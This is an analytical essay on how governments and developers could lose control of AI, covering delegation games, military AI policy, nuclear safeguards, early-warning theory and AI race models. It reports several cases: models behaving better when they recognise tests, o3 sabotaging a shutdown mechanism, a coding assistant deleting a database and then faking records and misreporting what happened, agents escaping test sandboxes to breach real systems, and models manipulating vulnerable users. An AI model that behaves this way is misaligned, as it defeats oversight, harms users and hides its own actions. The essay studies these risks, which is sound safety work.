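AI could weaken all of these needs. If AI produced most of a country's income, the government could tax AI profits instead of wages. Surveillance systems and autonomous weapons could help the government hold power without its soldiers' consent. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenues and can more easily ignore their citizens.

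The comparison with oil states is suggestive, but Norway grew rich on oil and stayed democratic. It had strong institutions before it found oil, and it still needed its citizens as workers and soldiers. A state that ran on AI would need its citizens for much less, so the danger might be greater than the record of oil states suggests. Being needed has never guaranteed good treatment, as the history of slavery shows, because it gives people leverage only if they can withhold what the state needs.

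Humans would not necessarily lose control if citizens lost their influence, because a dictator with obedient AI would still be in charge. For humans to lose control, officials would have to lose their influence too. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, while oversight boards need more AI to understand what they are reviewing. Each system could follow its instructions while the government as a whole gradually stopped doing what anyone wanted. One ministry's AI might look for benefit fraud, another's might raise tax revenue, and a third's might draft rules that made both tasks easier. Together, they could create far more surveillance than any minister had intended.

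Kulveit and colleagues count competition between states among the main pressures to hand decisions to AI, because a country that relies on people for defence or economic planning may fall behind one that gives more power to AI. AI officials would also appeal to rulers who could control them, because such officials would not build up their own power bases or refuse orders on grounds of conscience.

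*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that Kulveit et al. and Kasirzadeh assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The claim that states will stop needing workers depends on that assumption, since current AI cannot replace most workers. The assumption matters less for dependence and entanglement, which could deepen for years with existing AI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists a gradual handover to well-behaved AI as a catastrophic risk separate from takeover by misaligned AI. It notes that these risks rest on different assumptions, so rejecting the argument about takeover gives little reason to dismiss the one about delegation.

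### A delegation game

A simple game shows how two states could both delegate more than either wants. Suppose A and B each decide what share of their cyber defence to hand over to AI. If A hands over a share x and B a share y, let A's payoff be

40x + 80(x − y) − 100x².

The first term is the benefit A gets whatever B does, such as better protection against criminals. The second is the advantage of reacting faster than B, which becomes a disadvantage if B delegates more than A. The last term is the harm from lost oversight. It rises ever more steeply as A delegates more, because A would start with the decisions that are easiest to check. B's payoff has the same form.

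Whatever the other does, A and B each get the highest payoff by delegating 60%. If the two could agree on a common share, their speed advantages would cancel out and they would choose 20%. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B delegates 20% | B delegates 60% |
|---|---|---|
| **A delegates 20%** | 4, 4 | −28, 20 |
| **A delegates 60%** | 20, −28 | −12, −12 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both states delegate 60% of their decisions and each gets a payoff of −12, although each would have got 4 if both had stopped at 20%. Neither is faster than the other, but people in each country now make 40% of the decisions instead of 80%.

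The pressure depends on how much speed is worth. It is probably weaker in long-term intelligence analysis, where a day's delay may not matter, than in targeting, where a target may move within minutes. If the speed term were 20 instead of 80, each state would delegate 30% of its decisions. If better AI raised it to 140, each would delegate 90%, though the states would still do best if they all delegated 20%. As AI improved, officials could therefore hand over a little more each year without making any choice that looked reckless.

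The game leaves out accidents that cross borders, a central concern of *Technology Roulette* (2018), which former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Danzig argues that superiority is different from security, because a military lead deters attacks but cannot deter accidents. Rivals usually copy new technology soon after it appears, and they may take less care with it. Danzig therefore expects the pursuit of superiority to increase the risk of losing control. He urges the United States to help its opponents control their own systems, for example through shared controls and agreed ways of reporting accidents.

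Suppose each state also suffers half as much harm from its rival's lost oversight as the rival does. The share that would be best for both to choose falls from 20% to about 13%, but each state still chooses 60% because it ignores the harm it does to the other. Each now gets −30 instead of −12.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a race to build human-level AI is a prisoner's dilemma, partly because a state can influence whether its rival races. States that meet repeatedly could likewise reward each other for delegating less to AI. But each would have to know how much the other delegates, which is hard to see from outside. A centre where officers study every AI recommendation may look the same as one where they approve everything within a second.

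### The point of no easy return

A government loses practical control of a function it has handed to AI once taking that function back would require greater sacrifices than it is willing to make.

Suppose that returning work from the AI to people would leave cyber defence weak while the agency hires and trains them. This period would last two months at first and grow by 25% a year, as staff leave and other organisations come to rely on the AI. The government could tolerate at most 12 months. The period would reach 11.9 months after eight years and 14.9 after nine. Gradual growth would therefore take the agency past a threshold, the point of no easy return, early in the ninth year, although that year's changes would look much like those of the year before.

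The threshold also depends on what the government will tolerate. If relations with a rival became tense, the same government might accept only four months of weak defence. After five years of delegation, returning to human work would mean about six months of weak defence, so a crisis could put the government past the threshold overnight without any change in the AI. A shocking accident could have the opposite effect if it made voters willing to accept a long and expensive return to human work.

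Two rivals could also take functions back from AI with less risk if they did so together. Much of the danger of a weak defence is that the other side can exploit it, and that would matter less if both sides were slow at the same time. So the two states might still be able to reclaim a function by agreement when neither could do so alone, at least until both had lost the skills to perform it.

### What governments do now

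The US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026), set out its AI strategy in a memorandum of 9 January. In it, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, tells the department's leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, and he may have had ordinary errors in mind rather than AI that escapes control. Even so, he chooses speed in the delegation game's trade-off as a general rule, rather than for a particular system.

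Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. One of seven priority projects will develop AI agents for "battle management and decision support", from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes, and another will give leading models to the department's three million staff. Safety engineers would usually consider an untested system the risk, but according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treats barriers in testing and evaluation as operational risks.

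The memorandum orders officials to measure how fast they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, but not how well a unit could work if it had to stop using AI. It does require systems built from replaceable parts, which would reduce dependence on any one supplier by making it easier to switch to another company's model, but would not reduce dependence on AI.

None of this proves that American officers have already lost control. A decision-support project leaves the decision to a person, at least formally. But Annett and Giordano argue in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that the department's adoption of AI changes who has authority to decide, as well as speeding up existing work.

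Much less is public about which decisions Chinese forces have delegated to AI. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to build AI into both conventional forces and nuclear command. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that China's State Security Minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. His example was AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran, so he was using American use of AI to argue for its importance. Chinese military writers have discussed the subject for years. Yuan (2026) cites a 2022 article in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, on the competition to seize the "commanding heights" of future warfare. Such articles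 are evidence of ambition, and perhaps of the fear of falling behind, but they don't show how much Chinese officers let AI decide.

### Keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) takes this as a sign of growing international agreement that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a launch.

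Leaders have their own reasons not to let AI decide on nuclear war. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that an elected leader who proposed this would soon lose office. Authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to give up important decisions, and China's "Chairman Responsibility System" builds this reluctance into its command structure. This is a good argument that no government will openly hand over the final decision.

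The Biden–Xi statement on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons gives less assurance about the steps before that decision. AI could detect a supposed attack, judge who launched it and draw up the possible responses. A president with six minutes to choose from that list would still be in control as the statement defines it, but could do little except trust the system or ignore it. The Arms Control Association warns of commanders under pressure choosing from menus generated by algorithms. According to The Straits Times, Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) called the statement an important point of agreement, but noted signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

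SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) points out that governments have no shared definition of human control. Two states could therefore both promise to keep human control and still delegate very different amounts to AI. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and recommends that the two sides look for red lines both can accept.

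Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed limits on military AI for the United States and China in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* in September 2026. They wrote as participants in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua have run since 2019. Sisson proposes that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for incidents involving AI.

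The hotline is meant for cases in which one side's automated defence reacts to something suspicious and the other side mistakes the reaction for a deliberate attack. It would help only if officials knew what their own system had done and why. If they had delegated so much that they needed hours to find out, they could explain little in the few minutes available.

These proposals would keep people in charge of some of the most dangerous acts but do little to slow dependence on AI in analysis or routine defence. Neither government had adopted them when BOL News reported on them. The United States and China also refused to sign a declaration on military AI that 35 other countries signed at a summit in Spain in February 2026, according to RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026). In May, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI. Xiao (2026) notes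 in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two governments had held none for two years.

### Whether governments could take control back

Governments have reclaimed powers before. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States took over airport security from private companies and hired tens of thousands of federal screeners in about a year. Stock markets are a closer comparison, because traders had handed decisions to fast algorithms. When the algorithms caused sudden crashes, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading if prices move too quickly. Battlefields have no such safeguard, according to Foreign Policy (2018).

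Both cases had advantages that a state in an AI race might lack. New screeners could learn the job in weeks, while an intelligence analyst needs years to become experienced. The circuit breakers applied to every trader at once, so none lost speed relative to the others. No regulator can impose a pause on rival armies, and a state that paused alone would give its opponent an opening. The precedents are therefore encouraging for functions that people can relearn quickly or that rivals agree to slow down together. Danzig is pessimistic about the rest, citing insecure computer networks as evidence that once a society depends on a technology, regaining control is extremely costly and perhaps impossible.

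Armed forces also have a selfish reason not to delegate too much to AI, since unreliable systems can lose wars. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, find it plausible that wars other than those between great powers would push governments and armed groups to deploy AI that is harder to control. But this depends on safety measures greatly reducing speed or ability, and on that loss outweighing the fighters' preference for predictable weapons. They think the strongest case for giving AI more information and authority is a long war in which trained staff run short.

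In the delegation game, each state delegates less when AI is unreliable, because unreliability reduces the value of speed. This restraint weakens as AI improves, and people stop checking a system because it has been reliable. An army may also discover its mistake late, because in peacetime it can test its own AI but not how that AI will interact with an enemy's. Danzig expects such interactions to produce accidents.

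Laws might preserve control even if AI does most of the work. Ministers already delegate nearly everything to officials and still answer for the results. The American strategy stays within the law, since its board cannot waive statutes and its contracts must allow "any lawful use" of a model. So Congress could still impose limits that no official could remove.

A legal duty to keep a human in charge achieves little if that person can't understand or refuse what the AI recommends. Danzig judged in 2018 that keeping humans "in the loop" was already of "little and declining benefit". Kulveit and colleagues add that AI may come to draft and interpret the laws. A more useful law would require agencies to keep enough trained people to take functions back from AI, and to practise regularly with the AI switched off. Under Hegseth's strategy, such practice might put a unit's funding at risk, because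 exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI now face a budget review.

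## Whether warning signs would come first

A government that could take work back from AI, or a developer that could halt a training run, still has to know when to do it. Both need a warning sign, an event that shows people how close they are to losing control while they can still act. It isn't safe to assume that gradual change would bring plenty of warnings or that a sharp threshold would bring none, as people who expect each outcome often do.

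An event is useful as a warning only if it is more likely when danger is near than when danger is far away, somebody notices it, the people with the power to act believe it, and they have enough time left. If each of these four conditions had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones held, the chance of a useful warning would be only 41%.

Warnings also differ in how specific they are. Lenton (2011), writing about the climate, distinguishes knowing that an event could occur, judging that it is becoming more likely, and forecasting when it will come. Many experts accept that people could lose control of AI, but they disagree about how fast the danger is growing, and nobody can forecast the date with any confidence.

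### Why neither picture settles the matter

Warning signs can come before a sharp threshold. Researchers might see an AI getting better at the separate steps of an escape, or overconfident systems might try to escape and fail. But an AI waiting for a good opportunity, as in a treacherous turn, might give no sign.

A gradual decline can go unnoticed because each step looks normal. Suppose a ministry could do 0.4 percentage points less of its work without AI each month, while the measured share moves up or down by 3 points for ordinary reasons such as holidays. Anyone comparing one month with the next would see only random movement, yet after ten years the share would have fallen by 48 points. Officials who had kept the first year's figures could spot the trend within a few years, so getting a warning depends partly on what they chose to record before anything seemed wrong.

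### Early-warning theory for tipping points

Ecologists and climate scientists have a theory of how to detect a tipping point before reaching it. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) explains that many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, an effect called critical slowing down. A ball nudged in a deep bowl rolls back quickly, but it takes longer as the bowl gets shallower, and at the tipping point it does not return at all.

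Let y be a system's distance from its normal state, and suppose random shocks hit it at regular intervals. Then

yₙ₊₁ = a yₙ + σεₙ,

where σ is the typical size of a shock, εₙ is a random number with variance 1, and a is the fraction of a disturbance that remains when the next shock arrives. The variance of y, which measures how widely the system swings, is σ²/(1 − a²).

| a | Time for half of a disturbance to fade | Variance, if σ = 1 |
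|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 interval | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 intervals | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 intervals | 50 |

As *a* approaches 1, new shocks arrive before the old ones have faded. So people who do not know where the tipping point is can still look for slower recovery, wider swings and higher autocorrelation, meaning that each measurement is more like the one before.

The best evidence comes from a whole-lake experiment reported in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011). Researchers added top predators over three years to destabilise the lake's food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. Scheffer and colleagues cite eight abrupt changes in the ancient climate that each followed a rise in autocorrelation.

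Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, object that a system can tip without any such approach, because one large random shock can throw the ball out of a bowl that has not changed shape. The system doesn't slow down beforehand, so there is no warning to detect. They examined abrupt climate jumps from the last ice age, recorded in a Greenland ice core, and found no significant rise in variance and autocorrelation before any of them. The gaps between the jumps also fit a process in which the chance of a jump stays the same however long it has been since the last one. A continuing risk of losing control of AI would have the same structure, and people might get no sign in advance of the year in which it happened.

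Ditlevsen and Johnsen add that variance and autocorrelation should rise together near a tipping point, so a rise in only one of them is not enough to show that a tipping point is near. In *Early warning signals* (2013), Boettiger, Ross and Hastings describe some systems that shift suddenly without slowing down, and others that slow down but then change smoothly. They also describe models in which variance falls as collapse approaches, so the same change in variance could be a warning in one system and reassuring in another. Even under favourable assumptions, common indicators can have severe error rates, according to *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012).

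A fairly accurate signal can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it appears before 90% of collapses, and also in 10% of the systems that do not collapse. If 2% of systems collapse in a decade, a system that shows the signal has only a 15.5% chance of collapsing. Researchers who study only past collapses would miss this, because their data would include no false alarms.

### Whether the theory carries over to AI

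The theory applies to systems that return to normal after small disturbances and approach their tipping point slowly. Growing dependence on AI comes closest to fitting this description. If hospitals took longer each year to recover from equally large AI outages, that would be a fairly literal case of critical slowing down.

Officials could measure how fast a system recovers without waiting for an accident. Scheffer and colleagues point out that a very small experimental disturbance can show this without any risk of tipping the system, and that small local tests may reveal a danger to the whole. A government could switch off the AI in one tax office for a day each year and time the office's recovery.

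The theory fits an AI escaping control much less well. An AI that turned on people once its odds of success were good enough would have no reason to become erratic beforehand. New models also arrive in steps, and Scheffer and colleagues warn that these signals cannot reveal a shift caused by a fast change in outside conditions. And because people may lose control of AI only once, they may have no earlier cases to show where the threshold usually lies, as ecologists have from watching many lakes tip.

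AI developers could also destroy their own warning signs, much as traders who discover a pattern that predicts prices exploit it until it disappears. If developers train a model until it stops showing some worrying behaviour, the model may have become safer, or it may have learned when not to show it.

### How much an incident should change people's minds

Suppose someone thinks the threshold picture and the gradual picture equally likely. They expect at least one minor incident over the next few years with probability 0.9 if the gradual picture is right, and 0.5 if the threshold picture is right. If an incident happens, the probability of the gradual picture becomes

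(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 64%.

If none happens, it becomes

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 17%.

Seeing no incidents would be stronger evidence than seeing one, because incidents are fairly likely on both pictures but their absence would be surprising on the gradual one. The result also depends on the guess of 0.5 for the chance of an incident if the threshold is sharp. Someone who expected many clumsy, overconfident systems below the threshold might put that chance at 0.8, and an incident would then raise the probability of the gradual picture to only 53%.

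Secrecy weakens the evidence from a period without reported incidents. Suppose that when an incident happens, the public has only a 20% chance of hearing about it. News of an incident still raises the probability of the gradual picture to 64%, but silence lowers it only to 48%. A government that sees little of what happens inside a rival's laboratories should therefore take almost no comfort from hearing of no incidents.

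Whether control would be lost at a sharp threshold or gradually is a separate question from how near the danger is. An incident could make the gradual picture more likely and also show that AI had become more dangerous than people thought.

### Tests that an AI can recognise

Developers cannot simply wait for incidents, so they test their models for dangerous behaviour. But a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes work that OpenAI and Apollo Research published in September 2025. The models' written reasoning often showed awareness of being tested, and they took fewer covert actions when they were aware of it than when they were not.

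OpenAI and Apollo also trained models to scheme less. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that this training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. At least part of the drop seems to have come from the models' awareness that they were being tested, so the true improvement was probably smaller.

The same doubt applies to GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on OpenAI's test of whether models exceed their users' permission. Because Astra can do so much without writing out its reasoning, it might recognise a test without leaving any trace. This possibility makes the score less reassuring, though it does not show that Astra behaved well only because it recognised the test.

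Suppose a safe model passes a test 95% of the time and an unsafe one passes 20% of the time. If the two are equally likely before the test, a model that passes is 83% likely to be safe. Now suppose the unsafe model recognises 80% of tests and always passes those, while still passing 20% of the rest. It then passes 84% of the time overall, and a model that passes is only 53% likely to be safe.

Average scores can hide dangerous behaviour even when a model doesn't recognise the test. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite research in which models learned to manipulate vulnerable users, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, and behaved properly with everyone else. A test on typical users would miss the manipulation.

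A failed safety test is harder to dismiss than a passed one. In experiments by Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, the model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. A model trying to look safe would not have done that. Such failures show what a model may do when it isn't hiding its behavior, but they cannot show how many other models are hiding theirs.

### Indicators and warning levels

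Tkeshelashvili and colleagues want to watch for loss of control in the way that intelligence agencies watched for war. During the Cold War, American analysts listed events that might precede an attack, such as troop movements, and then looked for them. An indicator is something to watch for, and an indication is evidence that it is happening. The report proposes seven indicators:

| Indicator | What people would watch for |
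|---|---|
| Scheming | A model behaves well in tests but pursues other aims in use |
| Manipulation | It singles out vulnerable people or weakly supervised settings |
| Deception | It creates false beliefs by lying or leaving things out |
| Self-preservation | It hides mistakes or resists shutdown and correction |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | It seeks access, permissions or outside help that nobody approved |
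| Goal misgeneralisation | It succeeds in training but pursues the wrong aim in new situations |
| Model and behaviour drift | Its safe behaviour wears away over time in use |

Researchers have already seen all seven indicators in some form, so it is more useful to track how often and how severely they occur. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a scale from 0, for no indications, to 5, for an emergency in which controls have failed and corrections do not work. At level 1, indications appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that point to the same indicator. Level 3 requires consistent patterns across different uses, or two indicators in one system. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm.

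The scale gives governments and companies a common vocabulary, but it mixes how often failures happen with how serious they are. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues discuss the coding assistant that wiped a company's database in 2025, created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion, and wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data. They find three indicators in this case, along with concealment and real harm, so it has most of the features of level 4. Yet they describe it as isolated and quickly contained, which sounds more like level 2.

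Incident counts can also mislead because they rise with use. If people use AI ten times as much and it fails half as often per use, incidents increase fivefold although each use has become safer. The scale would be more informative if it also tracked the failure rate and how hard it was to regain control.

A series of levels also suits a danger that grows step by step, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect this one to. If there is a sharp threshold, the world might go straight from level 2 to level 5. They acknowledge that AI might escape control in unforeseen ways, that dangerous systems may already be in wide use by level 4, and that AI acts faster than people can respond. They take no position on which level the world is at now.

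### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's loss of control over its agents in July 2026 is a real case to check against the four conditions. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that during cybersecurity tests, the company's models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, including OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI attributes most of this to an unreleased research model running under reduced safeguards. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board.

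The incident was serious, but it was far from loss of control in the strict sense. The agents were looking for answers to their test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents were therefore more like careless systems than patient ones, so the case provides little evidence about whether a patient AI would reveal itself.

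Warning signs came before the Hugging Face breach. The behaviour behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* (2026), so there was time to act. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments.

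OpenAI was also slow to understand the attack itself. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that the company discovered it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the guardrails on its released products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. If so, OpenAI already had a way to detect the behaviour but was not using it where the behaviour occurred.

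The timing partly fits both pictures. The behaviour built up over months, as people who expect gradual change would predict, but Greenblatt reports that the agents found a universal way to cheat on their test within four hours. A weekly safety review could have caught the signs in May but would have been far too slow in July.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI for the outside inquiry described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period left out the weeks when the warning signs appeared. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR wants future investigators to examine whether misbehaviour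 emerged suddenly and whether particular training runs caused it. The answers would be useful evidence about whether loss of control would come at a sharp threshold or gradually.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, with some breaches as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Similar failures at both OpenAI and Anthropic are more worrying than two at one company, because they are harder to blame on a single firm's mistakes.

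### Whether the warnings changed conduct

The companies did change their practices, though mostly for weeks at a time. OpenAI promised tighter network protections, monitoring of its models' written reasoning and a more centralised response to incidents. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in some training and a hold on its largest planned training run, which ended on 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

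OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 20 September an agent in a training run again got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and, within days, announced a much broader pause for its most capable models. It later shelved the planned October release of Astra's successor. The company had missed or failed to act on warning signs before July, so it had learned to respond faster but not to prevent the problem.

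By then the leaders of several companies were openly asking for slower progress. Martin (2026), in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, attributes this change to the Hugging Face attack, clearer evidence that people could misuse AI to help build weapons, and the cumulative effect of many smaller warnings. A series of warnings may therefore persuade people who would have dismissed any one of them.

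Belief in the warnings was still not enough to produce a lasting slowdown. Martin compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, because none wants to slow down without assurance that the others will not take advantage. The companies also had a financial reason to keep going. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the two companies' leaders called for restraint. Sam Altman did say that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale. A costly delay is better evidence that he took the warnings seriously than a public statement would be.

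Governments responded with voluntary measures. On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a non-binding White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Four days earlier, the United States had announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Both measures are too recent to show whether the alarm will outlast the news coverage.

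The channel could help with secrecy. In the earlier example, silence from a rival lowered the probability of the gradual picture only from 50% to 48%, because the chance of hearing about an incident was 20%. If the channel raised that chance to 60%, silence would lower the probability of the gradual picture to 40%. But a government that reports an incident also reveals weaknesses in its safeguards, and perhaps how capable its AI has become. Each side would therefore be tempted to report only what the other already knew.

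## How much risk of losing control a rational state would accept

A government can believe a warning and still race, because holding back might mean falling behind a rival. Its risk tolerance is the highest probability of losing control at which it would still choose to race.

### The formula

Let w be the value to a state of racing and keeping control, b the value of falling behind, and zero the value of losing control. If the state races, the total risk of losing control is p. If only its rival races, the risk is q. The state does better to race when

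(1 − p)w > (1 − q)b,

so its risk tolerance is

p* = 1 − (1 − q)b/w.

If w is 100, b is 60 and the rival's AI is perfectly safe, the state accepts a risk of up to 40%. If the rival's AI carries a 20% risk, the state accepts up to 52%, because holding back would no longer keep it safe. A state will therefore accept more risk if its rival is reckless.

If only the winner's AI could escape control, a state that expected to win would accept the full 52% risk from its own AI. If both AIs could escape independently, it would accept only a 40% risk from its own, and the rival's 20% would bring the total to 52%.

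Fear of the rival can matter even more. Against a safe rival, a state that valued falling behind at 20, perhaps because it expected the rival to conquer it, would accept a risk of 80%, while a state that valued it at 90 would accept only 10%. Two governments that agree on how dangerous AI is could therefore still disagree about whether to race.

Racing doesn't guarantee victory, so w has to be the average of the values of winning and losing, weighted by the chance of each. If winning is worth 100, losing is worth 60 and a state that races has an even chance of winning, w is 80 and the risk of losing control that the state would accept falls to 25%.

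A state's tolerance for risk also changes if its rival would stop too, because the state then compares winning with a mutual pause. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026), a forum essay, calculates when such a pause would be stable. If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, neither side gains by breaking the pause once the risk exceeds 10%. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. The formula gives the same 10% if b is replaced with the value of a mutual pause, set at 90. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect this threshold, because neither side is losing while both pause.

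A state's risk tolerance is the highest probability of losing control that it would accept, and it depends on what the government wants and fears, whereas a capability threshold depends on what AI can do and how well people can resist it. Even if risk rose smoothly with capability, a state might stop at a definite level because the risk there had reached the most it would accept. On the gentle logistic curve used earlier, a state with a tolerance of 40% would stop at about level 46, and one with a tolerance of 52% at about level 51. A government's abrupt stop is therefore not evidence enough to conclude that the risk rose abruptly.

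### What models of AI races assume

The best-known model comes from "Racing to the precipice" (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team starts with some capability and gives up part of its performance to make its AI safer. The team with the best remaining performance wins, and the chance of disaster depends only on that team's safety effort. If the teams are hostile enough, the danger rises as they learn more about their own and each other's capability.

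Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, show that this result depends on assuming that the slightest lead guarantees victory. When luck matters more, public knowledge of capabilities is often safer than secrecy, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less. In their model, the losers' AI can also cause disasters. The more the losers' safety matters, the more dangerous the race becomes, partly because each team relies on the others to be careful.

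*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that learn about a technology over time and choose how powerful a version to deploy. The risk of disaster depends on how close that version comes to the limit of what they understand. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and losing the race reduces a state's utility by e, which measures the enmity between them. This makes e the highest risk of disaster a state would accept to turn certain defeat into certain victory when its rival's version carries no risk.

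With enmity at 0.3, the formula gives a tolerance of 30%. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, however, a risk just above 20% can already be enough for states to refrain from deploying the most powerful version they are able to build, probably because they can wait and deploy a safer one later. If safety research then cuts that risk to just below 17%, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage, and the race becomes more likely to end in disaster. Stafford and colleagues also find that when enmity is high, a state slightly behind may take more risk than one that is level, because cutting corners on safety is its only chance of winning.

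Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, give each country a choice between normal and accelerated development. The first country to build AI that can do most human mental work receives A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. A cautious country has only a chance x, below one half, of beating an accelerating one. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if

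(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a coordination game if c is larger.

If A is 100, B is 60 and x is 0.3, the dividing line is a cost of 8. A state that accelerated alone would raise its chance of coming first from 50% to 70%, and its average prize from 80 to 88. The risk-tolerance formula implies that it would accept only about a 9% risk of losing control for that gain. The 40% in the earlier example applies to a state that can turn certain defeat into certain victory by racing, which few states could reasonably expect.

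Once one country accelerates, though, both bear c whatever the second country does, so the second gains nothing by holding back. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, relies on this kind of cancellation. If a disaster would hit both sides equally and a state can't make it less likely by waiting, the state has no reason to wait, however large the disaster. In the formula, p equals q, so the state races whenever w is greater than b. Tan also assumes that the loser gets almost nothing, which makes racing even more attractive.

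Tan is right about a state whose restraint would change nothing. But a second project usually adds some risk of its own, which does not cancel. With w at 100 and b at 60, a state should still hold back if its own project would independently add a risk of more than 40%.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, fix the risk at 15% if the winner raced and at zero if it paused. They ask how bad losing control would have to be for states to pause. The answer divides their model into four strategic worlds:

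| World | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if not |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |

Their formulas give two thresholds when applied to equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty. Both states race if losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in the Trust world, and above 8.9 times both pause. The result changes if one state would have a 90% chance of winning when both follow the same policy, and losing control would be twice as bad as winning would be good. The leader then pauses whatever its rival does, but the laggard races. A large lead may therefore make the leader more careful without making the race safe.

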